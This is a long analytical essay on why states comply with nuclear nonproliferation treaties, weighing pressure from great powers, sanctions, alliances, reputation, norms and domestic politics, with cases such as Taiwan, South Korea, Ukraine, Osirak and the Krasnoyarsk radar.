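Many scholars think most countries keep to the nuclear treaties because the strongest states punish those that seek a bomb and protect those that go without one. They think this power explains adherence better than anything a treaty offers. In the 1970s, for example, Canada could threaten South Korea's supply of reactors, but only the United States could also threaten to withdraw the soldiers who defended the country. If they are right, a state should comply when it depends on a great power that wants it to, and cheat more often when it has no such patron or when its patron ignores violations.

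### Why two rivals worked together

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together during the Cold War. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman trace this to their experience with their own allies. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had helped China build nuclear plants, and the United States later planned a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles that West Germans would help crew. France and China built their own bombs. France left NATO's military command in 1966, and China became an open rival of the Soviet Union. Both superpowers concluded that an ally with a bomb was hard to control.

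However, a superpower that put pressure on an ally might lose it to the other side, and if only one superpower restrained its allies, the other would arm its own. Suppose that preventing the spread of the bomb brings each superpower a benefit of 15, and that stopping one determined state imposes a burden of 2 in the same units. Stopping ten such states is a burden of 20, which neither superpower would take on alone, though each would take on half. With forty such states, even half the burden is too much. Enforcement is therefore worthwhile for the superpowers only if most countries are content to go without the bomb as long as their neighbours do too, and those countries comply partly because they expect the superpowers to stop the others.

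Each superpower mainly restrained its own side. Moscow took back used fuel from reactors it had supplied to Eastern Europe, and pressed North Korea to join the NPT, which it did in 1985. Washington dropped its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet and pressed West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan to stay non-nuclear. Neither superpower generally helped a country that the other was restraining, so the country could not escape the pressure by changing sides.

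They also worked together outside their alliances. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet government told the United States, American satellites confirmed the finding, and Western governments pressed South Africa until it called off the test. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments often hid what they were doing and left other states worse off.

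The Italian historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that unruly allies were the main reason for it. In *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews introduced by Thomas Maddux, Nuti argues that Moscow cared above all about West Germany, and that both sides needed to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He quotes a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would risk a third world war. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China. Nuti's evidence suggests that the superpowers enforced the rule most consistently where their own safety was at stake.

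### The price of each member

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the superpowers as a single actor and asks what they must offer each country to forgo nuclear weapons. If only one of two rival states builds a bomb, it gains *z* and the other loses *z*, so *z* measures how much the rivalry matters. A bomb costs *c*. The superpowers give a reward *a* to a state that joins the treaty and impose a sanction *d* on one that stays out.

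If its rival goes without a bomb, a state gets a by joining and z − c − d by staying out and building one. It joins if a ≥ z − c − d, which rearranges to

z ≤ a + c + d

If its rival does build a bomb, the state compares −z + a with −c − d, which gives the same condition.

Let c = 2, a = 1 and d = 1. The treaty alone is then enough for any state with a z of 4 or less. A state with a z of 6 needs another 2, which a superpower can supply through a private deal, such as a promise of protection. If ten states out of 100 are in this position, the superpowers must supply 20 in total through private deals, while raising the treaty's reward by 2 for every state would take 200. A state with a z of 15 may need more than the superpowers are willing to give, in which case they leave it out and punish it.

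In Verdier's examples, Mexico and Senegal joined on the treaty's terms, South Korea and Ukraine needed more than those terms to join, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. The model explains why a treaty with identical terms for all its non-nuclear members came with such unequal side deals. But it assumes that the superpowers act together and that other states believe their threats.

*The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, follows the American side of this work over five decades. Gibbons credits the near-universal membership of the nuclear agreements to persistent American effort to bring states into the NPT, to make the treaty permanent in 1995, when its original 25-year term was ending, and later to spread the Additional Protocol. Countries closely tied to the United States usually agreed after diplomatic requests alone, while others agreed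 only after visits from senior officials, aid or threats.

The argument explains the general pattern better than some individual cases. Egypt receives more than a billion dollars in American military aid in most years, but it refuses to accept the Additional Protocol while Israel stays outside the NPT. Cuba, under an American embargo, joined the NPT in 2002 and brought the protocol into force two years later.

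### Sanctions that nobody has to impose

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions against nuclear programmes have worked better than their record suggests, because that record leaves out the countries that the threat of sanctions deterred. The record seems poor because Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all carried on under sanctions.

Suppose twenty governments are considering building a nuclear bomb, and fifteen of them depend on American aid, trade or protection. If the United States credibly threatens to cut off any government that starts a programme, those fifteen give up the idea. The other five go ahead and continue despite sanctions. An observer who counts only the sanctions imposed will find five failures and no successes, even though the threat deterred three-quarters of the governments.

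The American threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that required the president, unless he issued a waiver, to end most aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without full inspection, imported reprocessing equipment or tested a bomb. Nicholas Miller of Brown University compared countries around the world between 1950 and 2000 and listed every case in which the United States had imposed such sanctions. He found that countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start a weapons programme after the laws passed. The sanctions that Washington did impose mostly failed, and they fell on isolated governments with little to lose. By Miller's count, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

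Miller's comparison is more convincing than a simple count before and after 1976, because a general loss of interest in nuclear weapons should have affected independent countries as much as dependent ones. But few countries started programmes in either period, so the result depends largely on a handful of cases. Suppliers were also tightening their export rules in the same years, and those rules would have affected America's partners too.

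The theory also predicts that sanctions can stop a programme that is already running if the government did not expect them, since a government that expected them and went ahead has already decided that it can withstand them. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, finds that unexpected sanctions led Taiwan to change its mind.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan began working towards a bomb after China's first test in 1964. It bought a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium and began building a small reprocessing laboratory to extract it. By 1976 American officials had evidence that Taiwan was preparing to extract plutonium. They threatened its civilian nuclear supplies and its wider relationship with Washington, and in September Taiwan's government promised to give up reprocessing. In 1977 it accepted further demands, including changes to the reactor and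 closer American supervision.

The promise lasted only until the 1980s, when Taiwanese scientists secretly began building another reprocessing installation. A deputy director of their institute, who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988, and the US government then made Taiwan shut the reactor permanently. Pressure had worked a second time, but this time it depended on information from a spy inside the institute.

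South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened the reactor supply and the alliance, but they also promised to keep troops in the country. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. The following year President Jimmy Carter announced that American ground forces would leave after all, and South Korea's foreign minister told parliament that the country could make its own decision about nuclear weapons. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

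Both governments relied on the United States for defence, so the threat to abandon them was powerful. It was also awkward to use, because an ally that expects to be abandoned has more reason to want a bomb. American officials had to persuade Seoul that the United States would withdraw its protection if South Korea kept pursuing a bomb, and maintain it if South Korea stopped.

### Protection and the promise to Ukraine

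The United States now promises to defend about 30 non-nuclear countries, if necessary with nuclear weapons. They include Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of NATO. None has built a bomb since receiving the promise, though Britain and France built theirs after helping to found NATO.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the promise itself. The historian Hal Brands, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68*, wonders whether West Germany and South Korea trusted the words or the American troops on their soil. In *Atomic assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) gives more weight to the troops and concludes that alliances are better at keeping a country from starting a nuclear weapons programme than at ending one. South Korea fits this view, since its programme began when troops left.

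Ukraine received a much weaker promise. When the Soviet Union dissolved, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. The United States and Russia pressed Ukraine to hand them over. Ukraine wanted a security guarantee, but Washington would offer only "assurances". In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments, but none of them promised to defend it. Ukraine joined the NPT the same day, received reactor fuel and money in return, and sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996.

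Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and weapons, but Russia vetoed action in the Security Council both times. Ukraine has still remained in the NPT and kept cooperating with inspectors. This fits the pressure theory to some extent, because a country fighting with Western weapons could hardly risk losing them by starting a bomb programme. The lesson for other governments is less reassuring, because a great power pressed Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons and then attacked it, and nothing in the written promise could stop the attack.

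### After detection, what?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" Negotiators were focused on how to catch violations of a future test ban. Iklé pointed out that a government would still cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) sets out the reactions to a violation that Iklé considered. He thought world opinion was weak because people soon forget. Economic sanctions would worry cautious governments more than reckless ones, and the injured side might drop them to protect other interests. Military measures could either restore the balance that existed before the violation or go further and leave the cheat worse off. Iklé summed up restoring the balance, from the cheat's side, as "heads you lose,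 tails we're even". In the formula for deterrence, this leaves L, the loss from getting caught, at zero. Only going further makes L positive, and it requires the injured state to spend more on arms and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

Iklé was thinking mainly of two superpowers, but Roberts points out that most members of a global treaty are in no danger from any particular violation. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's programme in the 1990s, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. The violator may think its survival is at stake. Koch and colleagues found that violators cared more than enforcers in three of their four cases. In the fourth, the United States insisted for more than six years that the Soviet Union dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, and succeeded only after Gorbachev had come to power. Koch and colleagues doubt that American allies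 would have persisted so long if they had been parties to the treaty.

Failure to respond to a violation may also encourage other states to break the rules. Kaplow (2014) found strong evidence, in data on violations of nuclear agreements, that an institution's track record affects later compliance. States go without weapons partly because they expect others to do the same, so each unpunished violation gives them less reason to hold back.

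### From the IAEA to the Security Council

Once the IAEA's Board reports a state, enforcement passes to the UN Security Council, the only body that can order sanctions that bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, the same five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

| Case and year of the Board's report | What the Council did | What limited it |
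|---|---|---|
| Iraq (1991) | Demanded full access; inspectors dismantled the programme | Members were badly divided by 1998 |
| North Korea (1993) | Asked it to reconsider leaving the NPT | China opposed sanctions |
| North Korea (2003) | Imposed sanctions only in 2006, when it tested missiles and a bomb | China opposed earlier action |
| Iran (2006) | Imposed four rounds of sanctions by 2010 | Russia and China weakened the drafts |
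| Syria (2011) | Nothing | Russia and China had voted against the report |

The threat of a veto usually stops a proposal before anyone votes on it. Russia and China did not formally veto sanctions on North Korea until May 2022. In March 2024, Russia also ended the work of the experts who monitored existing sanctions.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Iran's supporters would therefore need a resolution, which any Western permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, called the step invalid and refused to recognise it. The procedure could restore the sanctions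 in law but could not make those two states apply them.

A threat of punishment also works only if compliance brings relief. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) argues that Washington has weakened its own threats by punishing adversaries even after they limited their programmes. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Some ambiguity about a violation can make it easier for a government to back down. Reid Pauly's research, summarised in the Watson Institute's *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021), finds that a government caught with technology that also has peaceful uses is more likely to comply if it can deny that it ever cheated.

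### Two attacks on reactors

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq belonged to the NPT, the reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and the agency's Board had not found Iraq in breach. Israel argued that inspectors would not stop Saddam Hussein from using the reactor to make a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

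The attack removed one route to plutonium but probably increased Iraq's determination. Iraqi scientists have since said that the large secret effort to enrich uranium began after the attack. Inspectors failed to find that programme before 1991.

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria that American intelligence believed was a reactor built with North Korean help. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it, but President George W. Bush refused and proposed taking the matter to the IAEA. Syria cleared the site and said little, other governments hardly protested, and the UN Security Council did not condemn anyone. There is no public evidence that Syria built another reactor.

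Both attacks enforced the NPT's aim without using its procedures, as did the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. The Syrian case shows that force can end a programme that depends on one building and foreign help. Iraq had more scientists and money, and could start again in secret. Bombing a safeguarded reactor also worsens the transparency–security trade-off, because it gives other governments a reason not to declare their plants.

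### Favoured states and powerful ones

Patrons often protect the states they are supposed to restrain. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and defence secretary Harold Brown said of American objections to the programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Aid resumed, and a 1985 law allowed it to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents certified this until 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Russia has also shielded Syria, and in 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the UN team investigating chemical attacks there.

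Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work the same reviews discuss, reply that Washington did not abandon its nonproliferation policy when it failed to stop a friendly state. It asked Israel, South Africa and Pakistan not to test or announce their weapons, which reduced the pressure on their neighbours to follow. This is a fair defence of American motives, but the three countries still had a bomb or the means to make one, and other governments noticed. *Enforcing Compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Cirincione 2005) argues that the United States needs dozens of other states to help enforce the rules, and that they will help only if the rules also constrain powerful states.

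Great powers also enforce the rules only as long as they have the power and a shared interest in doing so. Bell (2023) argues that every source of American influence over would-be nuclear states is declining, so Washington will have to offer more for each agreement. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, warned that the great-power cooperation that supports the NPT was eroding. Russia now relies on North Korean shells and soldiers in its war against Ukraine, so it has little reason to help disarm North Korea.

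Outside pressure explains least about why the strongest states keep to treaties. No country could have forced the United States to finish destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, or forced Russia to stay within New START's limits while it was breaking the INF Treaty. Fear that the other side would respond in kind may explain New START, but the United States had decided to give up its chemical weapons whatever Russia did. Pressure from powerful states doesn't explain the Ottawa treaty either. Canada, Norway and a coalition of campaigners led the effort to ban landmines, and more than 160 countries joined even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

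## The view that reputation, norms and officials hold states to their promises

Where outside pressure explains little of states' compliance, as with landmines, many lawyers and some political scientists attribute it to the promise itself. They think a state that has signed a treaty behaves differently from one that has only adopted the same policy. They propose three mechanisms, which writers often fail to distinguish.

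A government may keep a treaty because it fears that others will stop trusting it, because it believes that the forbidden act is wrong or that only backward countries do such things, or because its own officials, ministries and industries have work or standing that depends on the treaty. Suppose a defence minister is considering a secret stock of landmines. Fear of losing trust restrains the minister only if the stock might be discovered, whereas a belief that landmines are wrong works even in secret. Domestic interests restrain the minister if the people who would have to pay for the mines, store them or keep quiet about them prefer to keep the treaty, though that restraint may disappear after an election.

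### Compliance as the normal case

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) makes the best-known argument of this kind. Abram Chayes had been the State Department's chief lawyer under Kennedy, and Antonia Chayes a senior Air Force official under Carter. They assume that states comply by default, but do not claim to have proved it. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and they see no way to weigh the violations against the compliance. They think the opposite view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as impossible to test. They are probably right that neither view can be tested for treaties in general, though researchers have since measured the effects of particular treaties.

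They base the assumption on how governments work. No ministry has time to reconsider every treaty every day, so officials follow the rules until something important changes, and anyone who wants to break a rule has to persuade the rest. The treaty also reflects what many of those officials wanted. Before an American arms control negotiation, the State and Defense Departments, the military chiefs, the CIA and several other bodies bargain over the US position, and some of the same people later have to carry the treaty out. Chayes and Chayes quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec's observation that early meetings on the world trade rules resembled a reunion of their drafters. Those drafters would have been personally embarrassed by a breach.

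Officials can restrain a government that dislikes a treaty. The Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, but Congress insisted that it follow the strict reading of the ABM Treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

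### Honest breaches

Chayes and Chayes trace most breaches to unclear rules, weak capacity and delay, and relatively few to a decision to cheat. The ABM Treaty, for example, required new early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of the country. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 km from the border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that complied. The United States put opaque covers over missile silos during construction, although it had promised in SALT I not to obstruct Soviet satellites. The Partial Test Ban Treaty filled two or three pages, while START was the size of a telephone book. Longer treaties reduce such disputes but create loopholes.

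Other governments want to comply but cannot. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. Most of the rest were developing countries without the necessary expertise. Large changes also take time. The United States and Russia, for example, both missed deadlines for destroying their chemical weapons.

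If most breaches are like these, sanctions are usually the wrong response. Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and persistent questioning that makes a government justify its conduct until it has no excuses left. They would reserve harsher measures for the few deliberate violations.

Their account fits the minor failures well but not the worst ones. The Soviet Union understood what the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited, and Iraq was able to refrain from building a bomb. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is high mainly because most promises are easy to keep. Downs and Jones (2002) add in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that governments partly control all three excuses. A government can insist on vague wording, for example, or leave the responsible agency short of staff.

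### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Chayes and Chayes cite the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk as an example of persistent questioning. American satellites spotted it under construction in Siberia in 1983. It was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

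According to Hoffman (2010, *The Glasnost tours*), the CIA correctly concluded in a 1986 internal report that the radar was meant to close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network. Soviet planners had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. That December Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party defence official, admitted in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty (translation published by the National Security Archive). By then, therefore, the problem was no longer unclear rules, and it may never have been.

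In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov won permission to take members of the US Congress to the site, where the group took over 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year. Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantlement. In November the five ministers who handled Soviet arms control policy suggested that Moscow keep pressing for American concessions in return.

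The two sides reviewed the ABM Treaty in August 1988. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, conceded over lunch that the radar was in the wrong location. He offered to restrict its beam and let Americans inspect the result, and later suggested that the two countries run it together. He also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, and asked the Americans not to "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way. His American counterpart, William Burns, refused every compromise, and the review ended without agreement. According to a White House briefing paper from that November, quoted in a second State Department *Editorial Note*, the United States had told the Soviet Union that it would conclude no more strategic arms agreements until the violation was resolved.

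Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989. The following month, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports his argument that dismantling it would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to an agreement on strategic arms, and give Moscow the right to challenge American radars in Greenland and England. He also said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this claim dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' memo two years earlier.

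Pressure seems to have mattered more than consultation. Soviet officials knew by 1986 that the radar was a violation, but for almost three years the government offered less than the United States demanded. The pressure worked because Gorbachev wanted the agreement that Washington was withholding. Podvig shows in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that by 1987 Soviet leaders had come to see one of their own space-weapon programmes as an obstacle to arms control, and the programme soon stopped.

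The talks still helped by ruling out one half-measure after another. Because the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty while it complained, Moscow could still save the treaty by complying. Officials such as Katayev and outsiders such as Velikhov also made the official story harder to maintain inside the Soviet system.

### What a broken promise costs

Part of L, the loss from getting caught, is reputational cost, which is what a state loses in later dealings because others have seen it break a promise. Let V be the value of a state's future cooperation in one field, and q the share of that value it would lose because its partners trust it less. Across three fields, the reputational cost is

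q₁V₁ + q₂V₂ + q₃V₃

Suppose a state breaks an arms control treaty and each partner that reacts cuts its cooperation by 10 percent.

| Field | Value of future cooperation | Loss if partners in every field react | Loss if only arms control partners react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Arms control | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Environment | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 2 |

When a state would gain 10 by cheating and faces no other penalty, inspectors need a 50 percent chance of catching it to deter cheating if every partner would react (10/20). They need an 83 percent chance if only the arms control partners would react (10/12).

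Downs and Jones imagine that you hire a teenager to build a website and he fails to do it. If he has just moved to the neighbourhood, you might decide that he is unreliable and no longer let him look after your house. If he has worked well for you for years, you conclude only that he is bad at programming. Downs and Jones think states are closer to the second case, because they know each other's records, and so each state has several reputations. When a state breaks an agreement, others trust it less only in agreements where the burden of complying could change in similar ways, and which the state values no more than the one it broke.

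In the 1990s, for example, the United States was behind on its UN dues but paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organisation planned according to its record of paying them. European and American governments quarrelled over the banana trade while they fought Yugoslavia together. When Haitian security forces stopped American troops from landing at Port-au-Prince, one US policymaker lamented the damage to American credibility. But Germany did not need reassurance, because it knew that Washington valued Germany's defence far more than the mission to Haiti.

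This implies that in agreements whose benefits states can withhold from one another, such as alliances and trade deals, reputation protects powerful states best, because others value their cooperation most and hesitate to cheat them. A small state has more reason than a powerful one to worry when its partner has abandoned another small state. New governments have the most to gain from keeping their word, since nobody yet knows how they behave. Downs and Jones expect reputation to matter more in trade and security than in human rights or the environment.

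The record on nuclear arms fits the argument that a state does not have a single reputation across all its agreements. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 over Russia's alleged violation, but in 2021 it agreed to extend New START with Russia by five years. If Russia had a single general reputation for cheating, that extension should have been much harder.

Downs and Jones also separate reputation from linkage, their term for deliberately punishing a breach in another field. A government that distrusts a cheat protects itself where the next breach would hurt it most, while one that wants to coerce a cheat withholds whatever the cheat values most. The United States probably had both motives when it refused to sign a strategic arms treaty before the Soviet Union dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar, because an undetected breach of that treaty would have been dangerous and Gorbachev badly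 wanted it signed.

Their evidence is theory and examples, so it cannot show how large reputational costs are. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that most estimates of these costs are too low for security treaties, because they count only a violator's exclusion from later agreements. Neighbours may also see a violation as a sign of danger, and a government that arms in secret may then face a hostile alliance.

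Governments behave as if their reputations matter. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how an accused state first denies the violation or calls it an accident, and then plays down its seriousness or recommits to the rules. They developed the theory with cases of alleged torture in Sweden and Israel, but the Soviet Union followed much the same course over Krasnoyarsk. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster points out that reputation constrains a state less when its past conduct is a poor guide to its future conduct. A new government can then disown an old breach and even gain credit for doing so. After Shevardnadze's speech, an American official told the Los Angeles Times that Soviet candour increased confidence.

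### Leaders who come to reject the bomb

A government may forgo nuclear weapons because it thinks they are wrong, even if it is not worried about its reputation. In *Nonproliferation Norms*, Rublee (2009) looks for this kind of motive in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. Rublee distinguishes three processes: persuasion, in which leaders stop wanting the bomb; social conformity, in which they may still want it but care more about approval; and identification, in which they follow the example of a country that is important to them.

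Sweden is the most plausible case of persuasion. Its military commander publicly called for nuclear weapons in the 1950s. The governing party's women's federation campaigned against them, public support fell sharply over the next decade, and from 1962 Swedish diplomats were prominent in the disarmament talks in Geneva. But American fuel also became the cheaper choice for Swedish reactors during these years.

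Japan's leaders seem to have been less persuaded that nuclear weapons were wrong. In 1964 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if a rival had them. Three years later he announced that Japan would not make or possess them or allow them into the country. A secret study for his government concluded that a bomb would be expensive and would isolate Japan. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, much of the Japanese public did think the weapons were wrong, and no prime minister could ignore that. The main rival explanation for Japan's restraint is the American promise to defend it.

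Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981, although Israel had still not joined. Egypt had been campaigning since 1974 for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and ratification made that campaign more credible and American reactors easier to buy. By then Egypt had made peace with Israel and was receiving large amounts of American aid, so it is very hard to separate the desire for approval from material benefits as reasons for ratifying.

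All five of Rublee's countries ended up without a bomb, so the sample includes no government that faced the same disapproval and built one anyway. The cases can therefore show how norms might have worked, but not whether they changed the outcome. The evidence is also thinner for Sweden, which shares a chapter with Libya and Germany, than for Japan and Egypt, which have a chapter each. Most research treats the NPT as a result of restraint, not a cause of it. Rublee's work is the exception, according to a research memo published by the Stanton Foundation.

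### Rulers who depend on foreign trade

*Nuclear Logics* (Solingen 2007) explains nuclear restraint by how rulers stay in power. Some rulers depend on growth from exports and foreign investment. A bomb programme could frighten investors and bring sanctions, so it threatens the businesses and voters who support these rulers. Others depend on protected industries, state enterprises and nationalism, and have less foreign trade to lose. Solingen argues that a nuclear programme may even help them, because it sustains a large technical bureaucracy beyond normal budget control and provides material for nationalist myths.

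Solingen's nine cases follow a regional pattern. In East Asia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gave up the nuclear option while growing rich through trade, and North Korea, which was closed to the world economy, built a bomb. In the Middle East, Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya pursued nuclear weapons, and Egypt has been the exception in recent decades. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), an earlier version of the argument, holds that governments opening their economies are more likely to accept regional nuclear agreements. Argentina and Brazil fit this well, because they set up their joint inspectorate in 1991 under presidents who were removing barriers to trade.

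The sample is better than Rublee's for finding causes, since it includes countries that sought the bomb and countries that gave it up. But the three East Asian traders also depended on the United States for protection, so either trade or that protection could explain their restraint. Cause may also run the other way, because a country that pursues a bomb attracts sanctions that isolate it. India, which is outside the sample, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, seven years after it began to open its economy, although its weapons work started much earlier.

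Trade is only one domestic influence. Lee and Nacht (2020), in *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, argue that a government that complies loses political support among those who want the bomb, and one that arms loses support among those who oppose it. Joining a treaty can shift that balance by giving opponents a legal promise to cite. It is hard to predict which group will win. *The Domestic Politics of Nuclear Choices* warns that critics could dismiss researchers' many separate findings as a "laundry list" unless researchers connect them.

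### The unequal bargain

Domestic opponents of nuclear weapons have a harder argument to make when the nuclear powers keep their own. The NPT's disarmament clause, Article VI, has been in force for more than half a century, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them, and China's arsenal is growing. Many non-nuclear members complain that they have kept their side of the bargain while the nuclear powers have not. If states comply because they think the bargain is fair, this grievance should weaken their sense of obligation.

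The complaint led to a new treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 governments voted to adopt in July 2017. It forbids its members to make, own, use, threaten to use or host nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 members. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

Resentment at slow disarmament has so far led governments to seek further prohibitions on nuclear weapons, and no country has left the NPT over it. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires its members to keep at least the IAEA safeguards they already have. Tom Sauer and Joelien Pretorius examined withdrawal from the NPT as a way to press for disarmament in a 2022 article cited by H-Diplo (2024). Lee and Nacht listed polarisation among members as one of five challenges to the NPT and expected that more non-nuclear states might ignore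 the rules or leave. The current talk in Iran of leaving the NPT followed military attacks and a dispute over inspections, and had little to do with Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause.

So countries seem able to believe both that the bargain is unfair and that the weapons are wrong. Most of the countries in the 2017 treaty had no plans for a bomb, so their continued restraint is weak evidence that resentment is harmless. A better test is whether a country with advanced nuclear technology will accept new obligations. Brazil said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no additions to its NPT commitments until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it still has no Additional Protocol. But Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs, which gives it another reason to refuse.

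## Does membership change what states do?

About 185 states have joined the NPT as non-nuclear members, and none that remains in the treaty is known to have a bomb. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and all but South Sudan have a bomb. A selection effect alone could produce this record, so it does not prove that the treaty works.

The explanations predict different results from a fairer comparison. If governments join only treaties that already suit them, two governments that want the same things should behave alike even if only one is a member. If inspection, benefits or norms restrain members, the member should be less likely to build a bomb. Pressure from powerful states could produce either result, because the United States can punish a country for seeking a bomb whether or not it has joined the treaty.

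### Looking for a fair comparison

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay by Bressler for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes three kinds of government that belong to the treaty. The first never wanted a bomb. The second wanted one but joined reluctantly, because its allies insisted or it needed reactor technology, and then found that inspectors and the threat of sanctions kept it from building one. The third inherited membership from its predecessors and would like to leave, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains the second and third kinds but makes no difference to the first. All three have reason to say they never wanted a bomb, so nobody can tell them apart by asking.

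Researchers could instead compare each state's behaviour before and after it joined, but this can mislead, as South Africa shows. De Klerk ordered the dismantling of its six bombs in early 1990, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991, when the work was nearly complete. The comparison would show little change on joining, although the wish to join was one reason for dismantling the bombs.

Another approach is to match members with non-members that wanted the same things beforehand, but this requires measuring intentions that governments hide. The best evidence would come from an outside event that pushed some states into the treaty for reasons unrelated to the bomb. Such events are rare and usually change other things too. Spain, for example, explored building a bomb under Franco, joined the European Community in 1986 and joined the NPT in 1987. Even if joining the Community led Spain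 to join the NPT, Community membership also brought Euratom's inspectors and closer ties with Spain's neighbours, so nobody could credit Spain's later restraint to the NPT alone.

### What Fuhrmann and Lupu found

The most careful attempt at matching is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, which covers 1970 to 2000. To match states, they estimated how willing each one was to join treaties in general, based on the other treaties it had joined. Political scientists use a similar method to place legislators on a scale based on their votes. States that join many of the same treaties end up close together on the scale, and a state's position helps to predict whether it will ratify another treaty.

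Fuhrmann and Lupu combined this measure with other characteristics to estimate each state's chance of ratifying the NPT. They then matched members with non-members that had similar estimated chances, counting each country in each year as one observation. For example, they might match a member and a non-member that both had an estimated 60 percent chance of ratifying. They then compared how often the matched members and non-members pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

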